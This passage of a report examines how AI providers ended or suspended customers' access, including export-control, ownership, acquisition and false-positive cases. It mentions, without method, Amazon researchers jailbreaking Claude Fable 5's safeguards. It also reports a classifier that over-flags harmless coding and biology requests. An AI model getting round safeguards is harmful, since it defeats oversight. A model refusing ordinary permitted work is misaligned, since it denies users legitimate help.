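The block also affected developers outside China. The Decoder's *OpenAI to restrict API access for unsupported countries in July* describes one who received a warning and tried to comply by blocking visitors from the affected regions. The developer ran several projects with separate API credentials, could not tell which one the warning was about, and had to investigate them all. After the developer asked repeatedly, OpenAI's support staff said that the traffic came from China or Hong Kong, apparently through a small program on Cloudflare's network. This traffic made up about 5% of the total.

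### Anthropic's rule on ownership

A block based on location does not stop a Chinese company from getting access through a subsidiary in Singapore. Anthropic changed its terms in September 2025 to exclude such subsidiaries. Its *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) says the ban covers organizations controlled, through ownership, from regions where its products are not permitted, wherever those organizations operate, including those "more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly," by companies based in such regions.

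The change took effect immediately, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority-controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea*, so affected customers had no notice period. OODA Loop's *Anthropic to stop selling AI services to majority Chinese-owned groups* notes that the change could apply to groups as large as ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba.

The new part of Anthropic's policy was the test of ownership. OpenAI had limited sales to China more than a year earlier, and Anthropic's own terms already excluded the country, so Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) overstated the change when it called the policy the first such limit by a US AI company. The Daily Tribune's *AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) quotes a more careful description, that no major US AI company had imposed "a formal, public prohibition of this kind" before.

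Anthropic gave more reasons than OpenAI had. It argued that Chinese law can compel companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, whatever their employees prefer. It also warned that these companies could use its models to build military applications or train competing models through distillation, in which one model learns from another's answers.

Anthropic's argument is mostly about security, but distillation also threatens its business. The company wrote that the excluded companies could use its models to "compete globally with trusted technology companies" from the United States and allied countries. The policy also cost Anthropic business, an effect an executive discussed with the Financial Times, so quick profit was not the motive. But a company might accept lower sales now to protect larger sales later, and nothing Anthropic has published shows whether security or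 commercial concerns weighed more.

Anthropic cited "legal, regulatory, and security risks" to explain its existing regional limits, but it cited no law requiring the new ownership test. It adopted the test as its own policy, unlike its response to the US export-control order of June 2026. The policy resembles the banks' de-risking because it excludes a whole class of customers. However, it is not over-compliance in the usual sense, since Anthropic's stated reason was what the customers might do with its models rather than fear of a fine.

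Neither restriction appears to have been temporary. OpenAI's products were still unavailable in China when Anthropic announced its rule (Free Malaysia Today, *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities*, 2025). Anthropic's announcement was still on its website in July 2026.

### The 50 percent rule

Anthropic's threshold looks much like one that US sanctions lawyers have used for years. OFAC publishes a list of people and organizations whose property is blocked, so Americans generally may not deal with them. Blocked persons could avoid this by trading through unlisted companies, so the 50 percent rule automatically blocks any company in which they together own 50% or more. The rule is set out in OFAC's *Publication of Revised Guidance on Entities Owned by Persons Whose Property* (2014).

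If two blocked persons each own 25% of a trading company, the company is also blocked, because their stakes add up to 50%. If the trading company owns half of a shipping firm, the shipping firm is blocked too, because the trading company counts as a blocked person. This is true even though the two original owners indirectly hold only 25% of the shipping firm between them.

The EU has a similar test for companies it has not listed by name. Anthropic's test differs from both, mainly in the kind of owner it covers.

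| | OFAC's 50 percent rule | EU asset freeze | Anthropic's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner that matters | A blocked person or company | A listed person or company | Any company headquartered in an unsupported region |
| Threshold | 50% or more | 50% or more | More than 50% |
| Separate owners' stakes added together | Yes | Yes | Not spelled out |
| Control without such a stake | Not normally enough, but OFAC advises caution | Enough | Enough |
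| Possible exceptions | OFAC can authorize a transaction | National authorities can authorize some; the company can show that the listed owner does not benefit | None announced |

OFAC's 50 percent rule would not stop a Chinese toy manufacturer with no blocked owners from buying American software, but Anthropic's rule bars both the manufacturer and its majority-owned German subsidiary from using Claude. OFAC's rule does apply to a joint venture split equally between two owners if one of them is blocked. If one owner is instead Chinese but not blocked, the venture falls just short of Anthropic's threshold of more than 50 percent, and whether it may use Claude depends on who controls it.

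Control is harder to check than an ownership percentage, and OFAC's rule has become less clear about control. The law firm Davis Polk describes newer OFAC guidance on sham transactions, along with enforcement cases in which OFAC treated a trust as blocked because a blocked person could direct it, even without owning half. Davis Polk sees this as in tension with the 50 percent rule.

Nayara would have been a difficult case under any of these tests. Rosneft's 49.13% stake is below every threshold in the table. Another Russian investor, United Capital Partners, holds an indirect stake through Kesani, so the result depends on whether to add the two stakes together and how to count the indirect one. The EU avoided the problem by sanctioning Nayara itself.

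### Subsidiaries, foreign staff and resellers

Limits based on location and limits based on ownership exclude different people within the same multinational company. If a German manufacturer has an office in Shanghai, OpenAI's block stops the Shanghai staff from using its API, but their colleagues in Munich can still use it. If a Chinese group owns a manufacturer in Munich, Anthropic's rule excludes the Munich staff as well. *When Your AI Provider Says No* (2026), by the small software company OmbuLabs, points out that such a business can lose access "without moving anywhere".

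A company can also lose service when it is sold, if the provider restricts customers by ownership. Suppose a Chinese insurance group buys 60% of the claims-handling firm from the earlier example. The firm keeps its office, staff and clients, but is no longer allowed to use Anthropic's models. If the provider applies the rule on the day of the sale and the firm needs 30 working days to switch, it builds up the same backlog of 24,000 claims as in a suspension without notice. Unlike the staff at Nayara, the firm's managers would know about the sale in advance and could start switching early.

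A company under sanctions can also lose its foreign managers. Within a week of the listing, Nayara replaced its Italian chief executive, Alessandro Des Dorides, with a long-serving Russian executive, Sergei Denisov, according to The Moscow Times (2025). Other European executives also left abruptly. EU sanctions apply to EU citizens wherever they work, and the European Commission considers that labour can count as an economic resource. This gave European managers a personal legal reason to leave, although none is on record as citing it.

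Resellers have to apply a provider's rule to customers the provider never sees. A vendor can estimate where a request comes from by its internet address with almost no effort, but finding out who ultimately owns a customer may take hours of research. As with the banks' checks, small customers are the least attractive to keep, especially those with complicated ownership. Anthropic did not explain in its announcement how it would check ownership or how much checking it expected resellers to do.

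### What customers used instead

Nayara turned to the Indian company Rediff for email while Microsoft's service was down. Employees could write to each other again, but Rediff could not give them the old messages and files that Microsoft still held. A backup supplier is of limited use when the first supplier holds the only copy of the data.

Chinese developers had more choice. Within a day or so of the warning, Alibaba and Zhipu AI posted notices encouraging OpenAI's customers to switch to their models. Baidu also made them an offer. The number of customers who accepted is not known, and the speed of the offers does not show that switching was easy.

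Others could try to reach the same model through proxies or third-party apps. OODA Loop's *OpenAI to further block access by mainland China, Hong Kong-based developers* describes users in China relying on these, but OpenAI was now trying to stop this kind of access. A business that built its product on such access would have had no contract to protect it.

Buying access through a cloud host is a more orderly alternative, but it does not always help. OpenAI's 2024 warning concerned traffic to its own API. Microsoft's Azure sells access to OpenAI's models under separate contracts, so an Azure customer had to check Microsoft's country rules as well. Anthropic's ownership rule also affects customers who use Claude through other companies' clouds, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Bars Companies Majority-Owned by Chinese Entities from Buying its AI Services*. A Chinese-owned company in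 Germany therefore could not solve the problem by moving from Anthropic's API to a cloud host. It would need another provider's model or an open-weight model that it could run itself.

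## The June 2026 suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreign nationals access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, released three days earlier. Anthropic had no quick way to tell foreign users from Americans, so it switched both models off for everyone that night. Unlike Anthropic's earlier rule on Chinese ownership, which the company chose itself, this cutoff followed a government order and affected customers Anthropic wanted to keep.

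Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 use the same underlying model. Fable 5 was the public version, with strong safeguards against misuse, especially cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic supplied it only to a small number of organizations for defensive security work.

### From release to restoration

The events leading to the suspension began with Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and hosts its models. On the evening of June 11, Amazon gave administration officials a report that its researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). An Anthropic source told Axios that the government phoned at 1 p.m. the next day and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. Anthropic kept them running. It received the written order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, according to its *Statement on the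 US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

Customers who were following the news that Friday night had about an hour's warning. Willison (2026) notes in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, a blog entry that quotes Anthropic's announcement, that Fable 5 still worked at 9:01 p.m. Willison's script then sent the model a greeting about once a minute until 9:59 p.m., when it received an error with instructions to use Opus 4.8, a less capable Claude model. AWS had posted a notice at 9:26 p.m. that Anthropic wanted it to revoke access for all users in all regions, according to a copy in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026).

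| Date (Eastern time) | Event | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases both models | Customers in supported countries | A small group of security partners |
| June 12, 5:21 p.m. | The US order reaches Anthropic | No change yet | No change yet |
| June 12, about 10 p.m. | Anthropic ends access | No customers | No customers |
| June 26 | The Commerce Department exempts listed organizations | No customers | Listed US organizations |
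| June 30 | The department withdraws the controls | No customers until the next day | Listed US organizations |
| July 1 | Anthropic restores service | Customers in supported countries, with cloud hosts following | Listed US organizations, with others to follow |

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were still offline on June 24, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026), though some reports wrongly say access returned on June 18. The partial approval of June 26 covered only Mythos 5, leaving Fable 5 restricted, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) reports that more than 100 US companies and federal agencies regained access to Mythos 5 through that approval.

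### The legal instrument

The order was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell one company privately that it now needs a licence to export something. The department has fairly regularly used such letters to stop American chip companies from supplying particular buyers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic was much broader, requiring a licence before any transfer of the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

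Under these rules, a foreign person is roughly anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident, so a Canadian engineer on a work visa in Seattle counts. If an American company gives that engineer controlled technology, the law treats this as an export to Canada, known as a deemed export, even though the technology stays in the United States. This is why the order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

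Lutnick relied on two legal grounds, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The second ground fits the order poorly, since the order also applied to users with no link to military intelligence, such as a hospital in Manchester.

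Lawyers also dispute whether using a hosted model is an export. A Fable 5 customer never receives the weights. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department's export bureau advised that remote use of cloud software was not an export as long as no technology or source code was transferred. Congress was considering a bill to give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests that it did not already have that power.

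Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers a possible government reply that access might amount to handing over the technology, because a foreign laboratory could copy a model's abilities by distillation. The essay finds this unconvincing because the deemed-export rule does not cover a program's object code, the form that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can, with much work, reconstruct the source code from it.

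No court settled the question. Legion LegalTech, a customer in California, sued on June 23 but dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). S&P Global reports that in July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export bureau, told a House committee that "is informed" letters do not need the approval from other departments that licence applications need. The department can therefore quickly use the same kind of letter again.

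### Why Americans lost access too

Anthropic suspended access for everyone because the order took effect immediately and the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The letter threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for violations, Reuters reported in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), published by Dawn.

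Nationality is harder to check than location or ownership. OpenAI could block China by internet address, but an address doesn't show that a user in Boston is a German citizen. A provider can look up a company's owners once, but it would have to check the nationality of each user, and it often has no direct dealings with them. In the claims-handling example, Anthropic knows the vendor that holds the account and the vendor knows the claims firm, but only the firm knows which of its employees are American.

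Forrester's analysis *Total Recall* argues that Anthropic could have avoided the full shutdown if it had already been able to screen users by citizenship. Anthropic would also have had to show that its customers could keep foreign nationals out, and Forrester considers it even harder to ensure that hosts and resellers did the same.

The order did not forbid serving US citizens, so Anthropic refused lawful business by cutting them off, as the over-compliant banks did. But a bank that drops a client because checking it costs too much could have paid for the check, whereas Anthropic could not have bought a working one before the order took effect.

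The June 12 shutdown looks more like compliance with an order that Anthropic could not apply selectively than like over-compliance. A bank that refuses a legal payment for grain is usually avoiding a small chance of a violation, whereas Anthropic had customers around the world and would certainly have broken the order within minutes if it had kept serving everyone. Anthropic also restricted only the models the order named. Opus 4.8 stayed available, even though Anthropic said that model could find the same software flaws that had caused the alarm.

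The comparison with the banks becomes more apt as the suspension goes on. In two weeks, Anthropic could perhaps have verified the staff of a few large American customers. It did not say in either of its two statements what this would have cost or whether it tried. Negotiating an end to the order may have been faster. The June 26 approval exempted the listed organizations and their foreign employees, so nobody had to check individual passports.

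### The dispute over the risk

In his letter, Lutnick cited the fear that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models. Kessler later told Congress that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation. He said such assessments happen at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the department's AI testing body, and declined to confirm Amazon's role.

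David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, had given a fuller account in June, which Nolan (2026) summarizes in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both sides had found a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards. He said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and had reluctantly imposed the controls after Amodei refused. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company had never refused to fix anything and that the first call contained only the 90-minute demand, with no details (Fox Business, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

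Anthropic's main reply is that the bypass gave attackers no new abilities. It tested other models on the flaws in Amazon's report, and many weaker ones found them too, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable 5 to demonstrate an attack on one flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5. If Anthropic is right, the order did little to keep this ability from China, where Kimi's developer is based.

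These results deserve some caution because Anthropic ran the tests itself and had a financial interest in resuming sales. The tests also cover only what Amazon found, not everything someone might do with the same bypass. Administration officials told Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the full cyber capabilities of the more powerful model, while Anthropic says the technique exposed no capabilities unique to that model. Anthropic showed the report to Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who told Axios that the government's response was far out of line with the report's contents.

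The government had published no evidence of its own by late June, so outsiders could not compare the two assessments. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in statute. The administration and Anthropic disagreed partly about how much proof is enough. The administration regarded a partial bypass of a very capable model as reason to stop and fix it. Anthropic argued that this standard would halt nearly every new release, because no provider can prevent all jailbreaks.

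### What customers lost

The suspension lasted about 18 days, 12 of them weekdays. Forrester thought it probably did companies little harm, because most had tested Fable 5 during its three days on the market but had not yet built it into their products. This was an analyst's judgment rather than a survey finding, but it is plausible. All other Claude models kept working, so many customers could go back to what they had used the week before.

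A company may have depended on Fable 5 without choosing it. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised clients to check their model aliases and automatic routing, and warned in particular about software that switches to the latest model by itself.

If the claims firm's vendor had moved the firm's 800 daily claims to Fable 5 on release day and had no replacement during the suspension, the firm would have had a backlog of 9,600 claims by July 1. Switching to another provider takes the firm 30 working days, so the model would have come back well before the switch was finished. Returning to the model the firm had used on June 8 might have taken a few hours. Going back would be much harder a year after release, because nobody would have tested the old model recently and the provider might have retired it.

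Legion LegalTech, which builds software for lawyers, made the strongest claim of damage, telling the court that the harm was "immediate, irreparable, and existential". Some of its developers are Canadians working in Canada, who would have lost access even if Anthropic had been able to check everyone's nationality. But Legion could still use other Claude models, and it dropped the suit before a judge examined the claim.

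American security companies mostly lost time. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reports that many had been using Mythos to find software weaknesses before attackers did, and that Anthropic had opened it to more than 150 organizations earlier that month. More than a hundred executives signed a letter asking the administration to lift the ban, saying it had "taken the best models away from defenders". Companies with only American staff lost access because Anthropic could not apply the order selectively, not because the government considered them a risk.

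The British government's AI Security Institute lost access to the models while it was evaluating them. Al Carns, a member of Parliament, said that British hospitals, companies and researchers had been using Fable 5, but Nolan, who reported the remark, names none of them and mentions no disrupted treatment. European executives seem to have worried more about a future suspension than about this one. Marc Warner of the British AI company Faculty told Birchall (2026), in *'This is the least crazy AI is ever going to be'*, that the idea that the US could simply cut off access was one "almost nobody took seriously until this weekend". The order did not distinguish between friendly countries and others, so customers in India were in the same legal position as those in Europe.

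Choosing a second American provider would not necessarily protect a customer from such orders. An administration official told Axios that any model as capable as Mythos would have to go through the government before release. OpenAI initially limited its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). This delayed a launch but did not cut off anything OpenAI's customers already had.

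### The model that came back

Fable 5 itself had not changed when it returned on July 1. Only the safety classifiers were different, according to *Claude Fable 5 access restored on AI Gateway* (Zheng, 2026), a notice to customers of Vercel, which passes requests on to many providers' models.

Anthropic had worked with the government to train a new classifier to block the technique described in Amazon's report. It does so in over 99% of cases, but it also flags a larger number of harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. When a request to Fable 5 is flagged, Anthropic notifies the user and sends the request to Opus 4.8 instead.

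This fallback had existed since launch, when AWS told customers that Opus 4.8 would answer harmful prompts about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and health, and that they would pay only the Opus price for those prompts. The new classifier made the fallback more frequent in everyday programming, but Anthropic did not publish a fallback rate when it announced the change. As a hypothetical example, if a software company sends 10,000 debugging requests a day and the flagged share rises from 1% to 3%, Opus 4.8 answers 200 more of them each day, perhaps in ways that the company's tests of Fable 5 never covered.

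Pinning would not have prevented this, because the snapshot stayed the same. Anthropic announced the change with a date and a reason, so it was not a silent update either. But the notice about a flagged request goes to whoever sent it, which in the claims example is the vendor's software, so the claims firm may see only that some answers have become worse. Zheng also advised Vercel's customers to use fallbacks so that blocked requests would still get an answer.

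Some users complained within days that Fable 5 had become worse at coding and now blocked basic questions about biology, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. The coding complaint fits what Anthropic had announced, but the biology complaint is harder to attribute to the new classifier, which targeted a cybersecurity technique. Limits on biology had existed since launch, and after only three days of use in June, many people may have been meeting them for the first time.

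Access through cloud hosts came back unevenly. Anthropic promised to restore it "as quickly as possible" but gave no date. Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) describes a test at 2:50 a.m. Eastern time on July 1, in which the model worked through one route on Bedrock and returned errors through two others. AWS's sample code from launch used the two failing routes, so customers who had copied it would probably still have received errors. Bedrock's list of regions offering the model had grown from two to five but no longer included Stockholm, the only European region at launch. These findings come from one tester using one account in the first hours after access resumed.

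The restored access is also conditional. Lutnick lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for these and future models. He can reimpose the controls if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments, and customers would have no say in either.

### The Pentagon's designation

In a separate dispute, the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February, after the company declined contract terms that allowed the use of its models for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic cited concerns about mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, according to Nolan. The designation stops the Defense Department and its partners from using Anthropic's products, whereas the government's June action restricted whom Anthropic could serve. A defence contractor had to remove Claude from its own software,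 which would otherwise have kept receiving normal answers.

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) points out that the government now considered Anthropic too dangerous for either itself or foreigners to use. Sacks denied that the June order had anything to do with the earlier dispute. Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the same administration, said he could not tell whether the order targeted Anthropic in particular or came from extreme caution about national security.

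Anthropic challenged the designation in court, and the two sides were still litigating in Washington and California in late June 2026, according to The Next Web.

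## Windsurf, Cursor and closed accounts: access ended by the provider's own decision

SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor, an AI code editor, on August 14, 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying Cursor with models. OpenAI distrusted Cursor's new owner, and its contract allowed it to end the supply. No government had ordered the cutoff, whereas Anthropic took Fable 5 offline in June under a government order.

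Providers also cut off customers they suspect of breaking usage rules, sometimes with no warning. In April 2026 Anthropic closed the accounts of about 60 people at an Argentine company and restored them 15 hours later.

### OpenAI's notice to Cursor

Developers use Cursor to write software with help from several companies' AI models. They pay Cursor, and Cursor pays the providers, so Cursor has the same place in the supply chain as the vendor of the claims software.

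Cursor's agreement with OpenAI contained a change-of-control clause, which lets one party end a contract after the other gets a new owner. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, published on August 28, OpenAI proposed to shut off Cursor's access on November 12. The 76 days' notice was the longest the contract allowed. Until the cutoff, Cursor would keep the OpenAI models it already had but would not get new ones, such as the upcoming Astra.

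OpenAI wrote that it could not be confident SpaceX would obey its terms. It pointed to two other companies that Elon Musk had controlled and SpaceX now owned. Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought it, according to OpenAI, and Musk had admitted under oath that his AI company xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. xAI had used OpenAI's outputs to train its own model, Grok, a practice called distillation.

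Cursor could have supplied much more training material. *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026), from the market research firm IDC, explains that the editor generates a large stream of OpenAI answers about writing, reviewing and debugging code, which would be valuable for improving Grok. It also notes that nobody had accused Cursor itself of misusing OpenAI's models. Like a claims firm bought by a Chinese group, Cursor stood to lose a supplier because of its owner rather than anything it had done.

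OpenAI also had a commercial interest, since it sells its own coding tool, Codex, and IDC expected Codex to gain once a leading competitor no longer offered OpenAI's models directly. But leaving Cursor would have been expensive. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI ends a Cursor partnership it valued at more than $1B* (2026) cites a WIRED report that OpenAI valued the partnership at over $1 billion a year by the spring, and that Cursor was one of its five biggest customers at the start of 2026.

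Business Today's *OpenAI vs Elon Musk* (2026) reports that Cursor's co-founder Michael Truell played down the loss, putting OpenAI's models at about 5% of user traffic. Thibault Sottiaux, a product head at OpenAI, replied that the volume of text a model handles doesn't measure revenue, and asked Truell to show his calculation. Both companies' figures could be right if OpenAI's models cost more per request than the others, or if Cursor's users moved away from them between spring and August.

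Even if the 5% figure were accurate, it would not be enough to work out how much work was at risk. Every developer might have sent one request in twenty to OpenAI, in which case hardly anyone would have trouble switching, or one developer in twenty might have used only OpenAI and would have to replace it for all their work.

### A shutoff that never came

Musk wrote that he "couldn't care less" about OpenAI's decision (Shah and Kalia, *OpenAI to cut off AI models for SpaceX-owned Cursor*). Truell was more conciliatory and said the two companies were talking. He also said Cursor had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure" (Channel Insider, *OpenAI to Cut Cursor Off From Its Models After SpaceX Acquisition*). Within hours of the notice, Anthropic announced that it would add computing capacity for Claude in Cursor.

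When the November 12 deadline arrived, OpenAI extended it instead of ending access (Constantin, *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build*, 2026). On December 2, it announced a new agreement with SpaceX, which had just renamed the editor Grok Build. The editor now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra. Reuters also reports that more developers and businesses will get access to the Astra models (*OpenAI Reverses Plan To Cut SpaceX-Owned Grok Build Access To Its Models*, 2026).

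OpenAI said the agreement strengthens protections around the use of its models and their outputs, but described those protections only in general terms. It said technical progress by both teams had made the agreement possible. The protections fit OpenAI's original complaint that SpaceX might train Grok on answers from OpenAI's models. But the agreement also let OpenAI keep a very large customer, so the reversal does not show whether protecting its models or keeping the customer mattered more.

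The notice still created work for anyone who took it seriously. A company that needed 30 working days to switch models would have had to start by October 1, six weeks before the deadline. The deadline passed without a shutoff, so the work proved unnecessary, but nobody could have known this in September. Developers who waited kept the older OpenAI models but could not get Astra through Cursor's own service until the new agreement.

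### What a developer's own key could replace

During the notice period, OpenAI suggested ways for developers to keep using its models inside Cursor. The simplest was to open an OpenAI account, create a credential called an API key, and paste it into Cursor's settings. Requests would then run under the developer's contract with OpenAI instead of Cursor's.

According to OpenAI, a developer's own key worked only for Cursor's local Chat and Agent features, in which the developer asks a question or assigns a task from the desktop program. It did not cover autocomplete, automatic model selection, cloud agents, automations, or the tools that let other software call Cursor. Those features use models that Cursor supplies or selects itself.

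A freelancer who mostly asked questions in the chat window could therefore have continued almost as before by adding a key, but a key alone would not have let a company keep using OpenAI's models for cloud agents that fixed bugs overnight.

OpenAI also suggested using its Codex extension, which runs inside Cursor as a separate program, or accessing its models through a host such as Bedrock or Azure. The extension accepted a ChatGPT subscription, but the host route had the same gaps as a developer's own key. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026) suggests a third option for developers with no attachment to GPT, which is simply to use another of Cursor's models.

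OpenAI would have billed developers who used their own API keys at its API prices, on top of any Cursor subscription. A company with 200 developers would also have had to issue keys, set spending limits and replace leaked keys, all of which Cursor had previously handled.

In return, the developer would have had a direct relationship with OpenAI, including a right to whatever notice OpenAI's terms provide. Cursor's users had no such right. The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026) points out that their notice came from a contract they had never seen, and that EU switching rules protect customers who choose to leave a provider, not those whose provider cuts them off. Cursor's users learned of the shutoff immediately only because OpenAI announced it publicly.

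### Windsurf's five days

Windsurf, another AI code editor, got much less notice in June 2025, when Anthropic cut nearly all the capacity it sold directly to Windsurf for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a version of 3.7 that reasons at length before answering. Cognition's *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025) gives the notice as less than a week. Windsurf's chief executive at the time, Varun Mohan, said it was less than five days, according to The Mainstream's *Windsurf CEO Blasts Anthropic for Cutting Claude 3 Access* (2025).

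Anthropic cut Claude access for Windsurf, which OpenAI was reportedly about to buy for $3 billion. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, confirmed that the takeover reports were the main reason, saying it "would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025) reports that he also said computing power was short and Anthropic wanted to use it for lasting partnerships.

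The shortage probably mattered, but it does not explain why Anthropic chose to cut Windsurf's access in particular. Windsurf said it had always been willing to pay for the capacity, and Kaplan's remark makes it fairly clear that OpenAI was a factor. Windsurf also competed with Anthropic's own coding tool, Claude Code.

Windsurf found some replacement capacity at other hosts, but at first not enough for all its users. Paying users kept the Claude 3 models, with a warning about possible shortages. Users on free plans and trials lost direct access and had to supply their own API keys, which Neowin's *Anthropic cuts off Windsurf's Claude 3.x access* calls a big barrier to entry. Windsurf also discounted Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to shift some demand away from Claude.

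Anthropic had already withheld its newest model, Claude Sonnet 4, from Windsurf's own service, much as OpenAI later withheld Astra from Cursor. Windsurf's paying users got direct access to Sonnet 4 on July 16, about six weeks after Anthropic cut Windsurf off. By then OpenAI's planned purchase of Windsurf, the reason for the cutoff, had collapsed, and Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, was buying the company instead. OpenAI, by contrast, waited until SpaceX owned Cursor before cutting it off.

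Anthropic did not treat Cursor the way it had treated Windsurf, even though SpaceX develops a competing model. IDC thinks this is probably because Anthropic gets computing capacity from SpaceX. If so, to predict a cutoff, customers would need to know both whether a competitor has bought their vendor and what else the provider and the new owner buy from each other.

### Anthropic's withdrawal of OpenAI's own access

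In late July 2025, Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access to the Claude API. Anthropic's terms forbid customers from using Claude to build a competing product or service, according to a WIRED report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Revokes OpenAI's Access To Claude Over Terms of Service Violation*. An Anthropic spokesperson said that OpenAI's technical staff had been using Claude Code before the launch of GPT-5, OpenAI's next model, and called this a direct violation of the terms.

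OpenAI did not deny using Claude but described the purpose differently. According to Crouse (2025), in *Claude API Controversy*, its spokesperson told reporters that the access was for industry-standard benchmarking and safety improvements. The American Bazaar reports that OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools to compare Claude with its own models on coding, writing and safety.

AI companies commonly compare competitors' models with their own, and Anthropic said it would still give OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety evaluations. The dispute therefore seems to be about other uses, such as having Claude write code that went into OpenAI's products. Neither company published records that would settle it.

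This termination seems to have harmed nobody outside OpenAI, which had used Claude only for internal work. Cursor and Windsurf, by contrast, had put other companies' models into products that many developers relied on.

| | Cursor, 2026 | Windsurf, 2025 | OpenAI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | 76 days, then an extension | Less than five days | None reported |
| Share of work affected | About 5% of traffic, according to Cursor | Nearly all direct capacity for three Claude models; share of all work unknown | Unknown |
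| Provider's stated reason | Distrust of the new owner | Reported purchase by a competitor; limited computing power | Breach of the ban on building competing products |
| Alternatives | Other models, users' own keys, Codex extension | Other hosts, other models, users' own keys | Its own models |
| Outcome | New agreement, no shutoff | Direct access to a newer Claude model after about six weeks | Offer of access for benchmarking and safety tests only |

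With 76 days' notice, the claims firm could finish its 30-day switch before the shutoff, but with only five working days' notice and no other host, it would build up a backlog of 20,000 claims.

### Sixty accounts in Argentina

Belo is a financial technology company in Argentina. On April 17, 2026, Belo executive Patricio Molina complained on X that Anthropic had shut down all of the company's Claude accounts, more than 60 in total. Staff lost their integrations between Claude and other software, their saved instructions, and their conversation histories.

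Anthropic said in its email that its automated systems had detected "a high volume of signals" of policy violations and that its team had reviewed them. It did not name the policy or the conduct. To appeal, Belo had to fill out a Google Form, according to NDTV's *Anthropic's Claude Shut Down Firm Without Explanation, Claims CTO And Issues Warning*.

Belo regained access after 15 hours. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* (2026) notes that nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether it corrected the mistake on its own or because of the publicity. Other users wrote that they had been submitting the same form for months without success. Their complaints are unverified, but if they are typical, a company with fewer followers might have waited much longer than Belo.

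Molina wrote that the suspension was "apparently" a false positive, meaning that the system had flagged innocent behaviour. The quick restoration supports this but does not prove it, since Anthropic might have found a real violation by one employee and decided that closing 60 accounts was excessive. The OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Wrongly Suspends Fintech Firm's Accounts, Disrupting Operations* (2026) also calls it a false positive, but software generated that entry from news reports, so it is not independent evidence. If Molina is right, the human review that Anthropic described in its email also failed.

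Molina concluded that a company should never depend on one provider, but he also described the drawbacks of using several. Staff need training on each, and their conversation histories end up scattered. Roughly 47% of chief information officers had no defined response to an unexplained suspension, according to the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia in Computerworld's *Using AI to automatically cancel customers?* (2025).

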